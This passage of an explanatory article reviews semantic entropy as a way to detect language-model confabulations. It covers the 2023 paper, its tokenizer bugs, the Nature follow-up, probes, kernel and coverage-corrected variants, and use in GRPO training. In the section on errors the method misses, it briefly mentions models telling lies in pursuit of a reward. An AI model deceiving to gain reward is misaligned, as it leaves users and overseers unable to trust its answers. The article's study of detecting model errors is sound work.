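Across the 12 combinations, semantic entropy was never the best or worst method. Predictive entropy came last in nine, which supports the paper's criticism that it treats differences in wording as uncertainty. But p(True) came first in three, all with 7B or 8B models trained to follow instructions. The use of OPT models probably contributed a lot to its poor results in 2023. With only 100 answers per combination, close rankings are unreliable, but these patterns are fairly consistent.

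Ilia and Aziz also surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that used automatic marking, only 14 checked it against human judgement, as Kuhn and colleagues did.

### The tokenizer bugs

In 2024, OATML said in a blog post that "subtle bugs" in the code had made the 2023 results "much worse than they would have been otherwise". The bugs involved tokenizers, which convert text into tokens and back. In the post, OATML gave no corrected scores and did not explain which methods the bugs affected.

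The bugs probably made semantic entropy's 2023 scores too low, but their effect on its lead over the baselines is less clear. If they affected only the clustering, the true lead was larger. If they distorted the sampled answers or their probabilities, they also lowered the baselines' scores, and the true lead could have been larger or smaller. The *Nature* paper reports a much larger lead over naive entropy, with average scores of 0.790 and 0.691. But it also used newer models, whole-sentence answers and a corrected entropy formula, so the larger lead can't be used to measure the bugs' effect.

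## How was the paper received, and what did the Nature paper change?

ICLR gave *Semantic Uncertainty* its "top 25%" label. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview*, the conference accepted 1,575 of 4,955 submissions that year, labeling 280 of them "top 25%" and another 91 "top 5%", the higher label. The percentages apparently refer to accepted papers, because the two groups together make up 24% of those but only 7.5% of submissions. The 280 papers had an average review score of 7.2, compared with 5.1 for all submissions.

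The follow-up appeared in *Nature* on 19 June 2024, with Jannik Kossen, also of OATML, joining the three original authors. It presents semantic entropy as a way to detect confabulations, which OATML defines as claims that are wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details, such as the random seed used for sampling. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave KRAS G12D instead.

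### What stayed and what changed

The basic method is the same, again with ten sampled answers per question. Almost everything around it is different.

| | 2023 paper | *Nature* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OPT, 2.7B to 30B | Llama 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct, 7B to 70B; GPT-4 for biographies |
| Questions | TriviaQA, and CoQA with its passages | Five question sets, all without passages |
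| Answers | Mostly short phrases | Whole sentences, 96 characters on average |
| Entailment judge | DeBERTa | GPT-3.5 |
| Marking | Rouge-L | GPT-4 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.5 | 1 |

The five sets cover trivia, Wikipedia facts, biomedicine, real Google queries and primary-school mathematics. OATML left out the source passages because newer models made too few mistakes with them.

To compare two answers, OATML gave GPT-3.5 the question and both answers, and asked whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The team chose GPT-3.5 because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. GPT-4 graded each answer by judging whether it meant the same as the reference answer, because word overlap no longer worked now that the answers were full sentences. The team also used the corrected entropy formula and had fixed the tokenizer bugs.

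### Discrete semantic entropy

The standard formula needs token probabilities, which GPT-4 did not provide at the time. OATML therefore introduced discrete semantic entropy, which only counts answers. If *n*ᵢ of *M* sampled answers fall in cluster *i*, then

$$DSE(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{n_i}{M} \ln \frac{n_i}{M}$$

Suppose seven of ten answers are Paris, two are Rome and one is London. The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten had the same meaning and ln 10, about 2.30, if all ten had different meanings.

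The score is coarse, because ten answers can form only 42 combinations of group sizes, and it can't rank questions on which all ten answers agree. Even so, OATML found that it performed about as well as the standard version. The method can therefore be used with any chatbot that can answer the same question repeatedly, as long as something else can group the answers by meaning.

### The results and the wider margin

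The Nature paper tested six models on five question sets, giving 30 combinations with 400 test questions each. Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for p(True), 0.691 for naive entropy (the paper's name for length-normalised predictive entropy) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer would be right. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. p(True) seemed to improve with model size, and OATML suggests that it might become more competitive for very capable models.

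The team also measured how much accuracy improves when a system refuses to answer the questions with the highest uncertainty, which is closer to how someone might use semantic entropy in a product. Semantic entropy did best on this measure too.

The lead over naive entropy was 0.099, compared with 0.026 on TriviaQA and 0.014 on CoQA in 2023. An AUROC from 400 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.02, and averaging over 30 combinations makes that error much smaller, so chance doesn't plausibly explain the difference.

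Longer answers probably account for much of it, since there are many more ways to word a sentence than a name. Similarly, *The Illusion of Progress* found that semantic entropy had only a small lead for Llama 3.1 8B when examples in the prompt encouraged a standard answer format.

OATML made all of the changes in the *Nature* paper at once, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. The new formula and bug fixes may have helped semantic entropy more than the baseline. The higher temperature may have hurt the baseline, and the new marking could have changed either score. The paper's short-answer experiments don't isolate the effect of answer length, because they also use a different marking method, word overlap. Separating the causes would require changing one thing at a time on the same models and questions.

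### Checking claims in biographies

A paragraph contains many claims, and two versions of it may agree on some and not others. Regenerating each sentence doesn't solve this, because the model might write about a person's family one time and their profession the next. That variation reflects uncertainty about what to mention, not about the facts. OATML instead tested individual claims in the following way:

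1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times.
4. The three answers and the original claim go into clusters, and the discrete formula gives an entropy for each question.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

If more than half of the answers to a question were refusals, containing words such as "unknown" or "not provided", the team set the entropy to its maximum.

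They tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of which the team found to be wrong. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than p(True) and better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But when the system rejected more than about 20% of the claims, p(True) gave slightly higher accuracy on the rest.

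This result is encouraging, but the test was small. Claims about the same person are unlikely to be independent, so the test provides less information than 150 separate questions would. The method also takes a lot of computation, since an average biography had about seven claims and needed around 43 questions and 129 extra answers. OATML reports that writing well-targeted questions was the hardest step and the main source of errors.

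### Errors that semantic entropy misses

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero. OATML therefore excludes three kinds of error from its claim: false beliefs learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward. Its blog post also excludes cases where a model's training does not carry over to a new setting.

Farquhar repeated the warning in the University of Oxford's press release for the *Nature* paper, *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*. Farquhar said that the method will not catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures occur when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic". A low score is therefore evidence that the model isn't guessing, but its answer can still be wrong.

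The reported AUROCs count every wrong answer, including the consistent ones that the method cannot detect, so OATML describes them as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. OATML also argues that confabulations must be a major category of error, since semantic entropy beat a trained classifier that could in principle detect other kinds of error too. That argument is weaker than it sounds because the classifier was simple and had only 400 training questions per dataset, so it may have missed many errors that a better classifier would find.

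A model's internal activations can indicate uncertainty that its answers don't show. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model's sampled answers to a mathematics question all agree on a wrong result, so semantic uncertainty is low. But the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at each token, lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. The model is very small (0.5 billion parameters), so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

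### Reducing the cost

The blog post estimates that sampling and clustering together take ten times the computation of a plain answer. OATML compares this to the computation needed for chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In the press release, Gal called it "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. The comparison is less reassuring for models that already reason at length, because every extra sample needs its own reasoning.

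In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid repeated sampling by predicting semantic entropy from the hidden state of a single answer. To train the predictor, they sample ten answers to each training question and compute the discrete semantic entropy. They label each question "high" or "low", choosing the cut-off that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible. They then train a logistic regression, the probe, to predict the label from the hidden state. Once trained, the probe requires almost no extra computation.

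Training these probes requires no right-or-wrong labels, because they learn to predict the model's own semantic entropy. Kossen and colleagues compared them with probes trained directly to predict correctness, and found that the semantic entropy probes worked better on new question sets. They argue that semantic entropy is a property of the model, so it should be easier to read from the model's hidden states than truth, which depends on outside facts. The probes could also predict high entropy from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer.

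Semantic entropy probes did not perform as well as full sampling, however, and they require access to the model's hidden states, which many commercial models don't provide. They also miss errors that the model makes consistently, because they are trained to predict semantic entropy, which does not detect those errors either. They seem most useful as a first check that takes little compute, with full sampling for the doubtful cases.

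### Degrees of similarity

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different, which caused the false alarm over BSkyB's launch date. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no decision with a degree of similarity.

They use an entailment classifier to compare every pair of answers and turn the results into a matrix of similarities, scaled so that its diagonal sums to one. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues λᵢ, known as the von Neumann entropy:

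$$KLE(x) = -\sum_{i} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

For two answers with similarity *s*, the matrix and its eigenvalues are

$$K = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1+s}{2}, \ \frac{1-s}{2}$$

The score is ln 2, or 0.69, if the answers are unrelated (*s* = 0), and 0 if they mean the same thing (*s* = 1). Two dates with a similarity of 0.8 would score 0.33. When every similarity is either 0 or 1 and the answers form separate clusters, the eigenvalues are the clusters' shares of the sample, so the score equals discrete semantic entropy. Nikitin and colleagues prove more generally that their method includes semantic entropy as a special case and can make distinctions that semantic entropy cannot.

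They tested it on 60 combinations of model and dataset, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, and report better results than earlier methods. The method still depends on the entailment classifier, and users must also choose how to convert the classifier's output into similarities. It also compares every pair of answers, although the matrix calculation itself takes very little time.

### Meanings the sample misses

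Ten answers can have at most ten meanings, so discrete semantic entropy with ten samples cannot exceed 2.30. It would be far too low for the first section's request to name a composite number, where the true value was 4.30. Like the standard formula, it leaves out any meaning that doesn't appear in the sample.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, presented at ICLR 2026, measured this error and proposed a correction. They borrowed it from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The basic idea is that a sample with many one-off sightings has probably missed other species. If *f*₁ clusters contain a single answer each, the estimated share of the probability that the sample covers is

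$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{M}$$

In the example with seven, two and one answers, one cluster has a single member, so the estimated coverage is 0.9. The correction multiplies the three shares by 0.9 and then gives extra weight to clusters that a sample of ten could easily have missed, which raises the entropy from 0.80 to 1.00. McCabe and colleagues also estimate the number of meanings from the entailment classifier's probabilities, and use whichever estimate is higher. Their method therefore still produces an estimate when all ten samples differ in meaning and the estimated coverage is zero.

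They tested five models, from 3.8B to 12B, on four question sets. The true entropy is unknown, so they used semantic entropy from 100 samples as a stand-in. Their correction had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. It reduced the error from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83 on BioASQ, a biomedical set, and from 0.09–0.68 to 0.06–0.45 on HotpotQA, whose questions each have one correct answer. The version that uses token probabilities also underestimated entropy.

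A score that is too low everywhere can still rank questions correctly, so these gains do not necessarily improve error detection. The correction did improve it, and overall beat the other direct estimates of semantic entropy. Two estimates of the number of meanings did better still, and shared the top ranking with Kernel Language Entropy. This fits the 2023 finding that counting clusters worked almost as well as entropy on TriviaQA. One of the two estimates is based on degrees of similarity, so the result also independently supports using them.

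McCabe and colleagues took the clusters as given. They point out that wrongly splitting equivalent answers raises entropy, which can offset the effect of unseen meanings. Correcting only one of the two errors could therefore make some scores worse.

Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda reached a similar conclusion about exact answers in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*. Their experiments showed that the probability of answers outside the sample is crucial for measuring uncertainty, and they recommend that future methods account for it.

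### Semantic entropy as a training signal

Researchers have also started using semantic entropy to train models, including with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This form of reinforcement learning samples several responses to each question, scores each one, and makes those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Some versions of GRPO make smaller updates when semantic entropy is high, on the assumption that disagreement among the responses indicates an unreliable training signal.

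Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, object that this can suppress the most useful questions. Suppose a model gives eight responses to a question, with four right answers in one cluster and four wrong answers in another. The entropy is 0.69, and the model can learn a lot from the contrast. Suppose instead that the eight responses are divided equally between two wrong answers. The entropy is again 0.69, but every reward is the same, so there is nothing to learn. Semantic entropy does not depend on the rewards, so using it to scale the updates would reduce both equally.

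Zhang and colleagues also object that semantic entropy ignores how far apart the responses are. A small slip in a mostly correct solution counts as much as a completely different approach, though the two may push the model's parameters in very different directions. They extend their criticism to kernel-based scores, but this objection applies much less to those, which measure similarity.

Their alternative measures the distance between responses and also accounts for how much the rewards vary. It tracked the variability of training updates better than entropy did, more clearly on NarrativeQA than on Qasper, two sets of questions about long documents. They also report better results after training on question answering and mathematics. The objections apply to choosing what a model should learn from, a different task from warning a user about an answer. No reward is available when warning a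 user, and disagreement among the answers is a reason for caution even if one of them is right.
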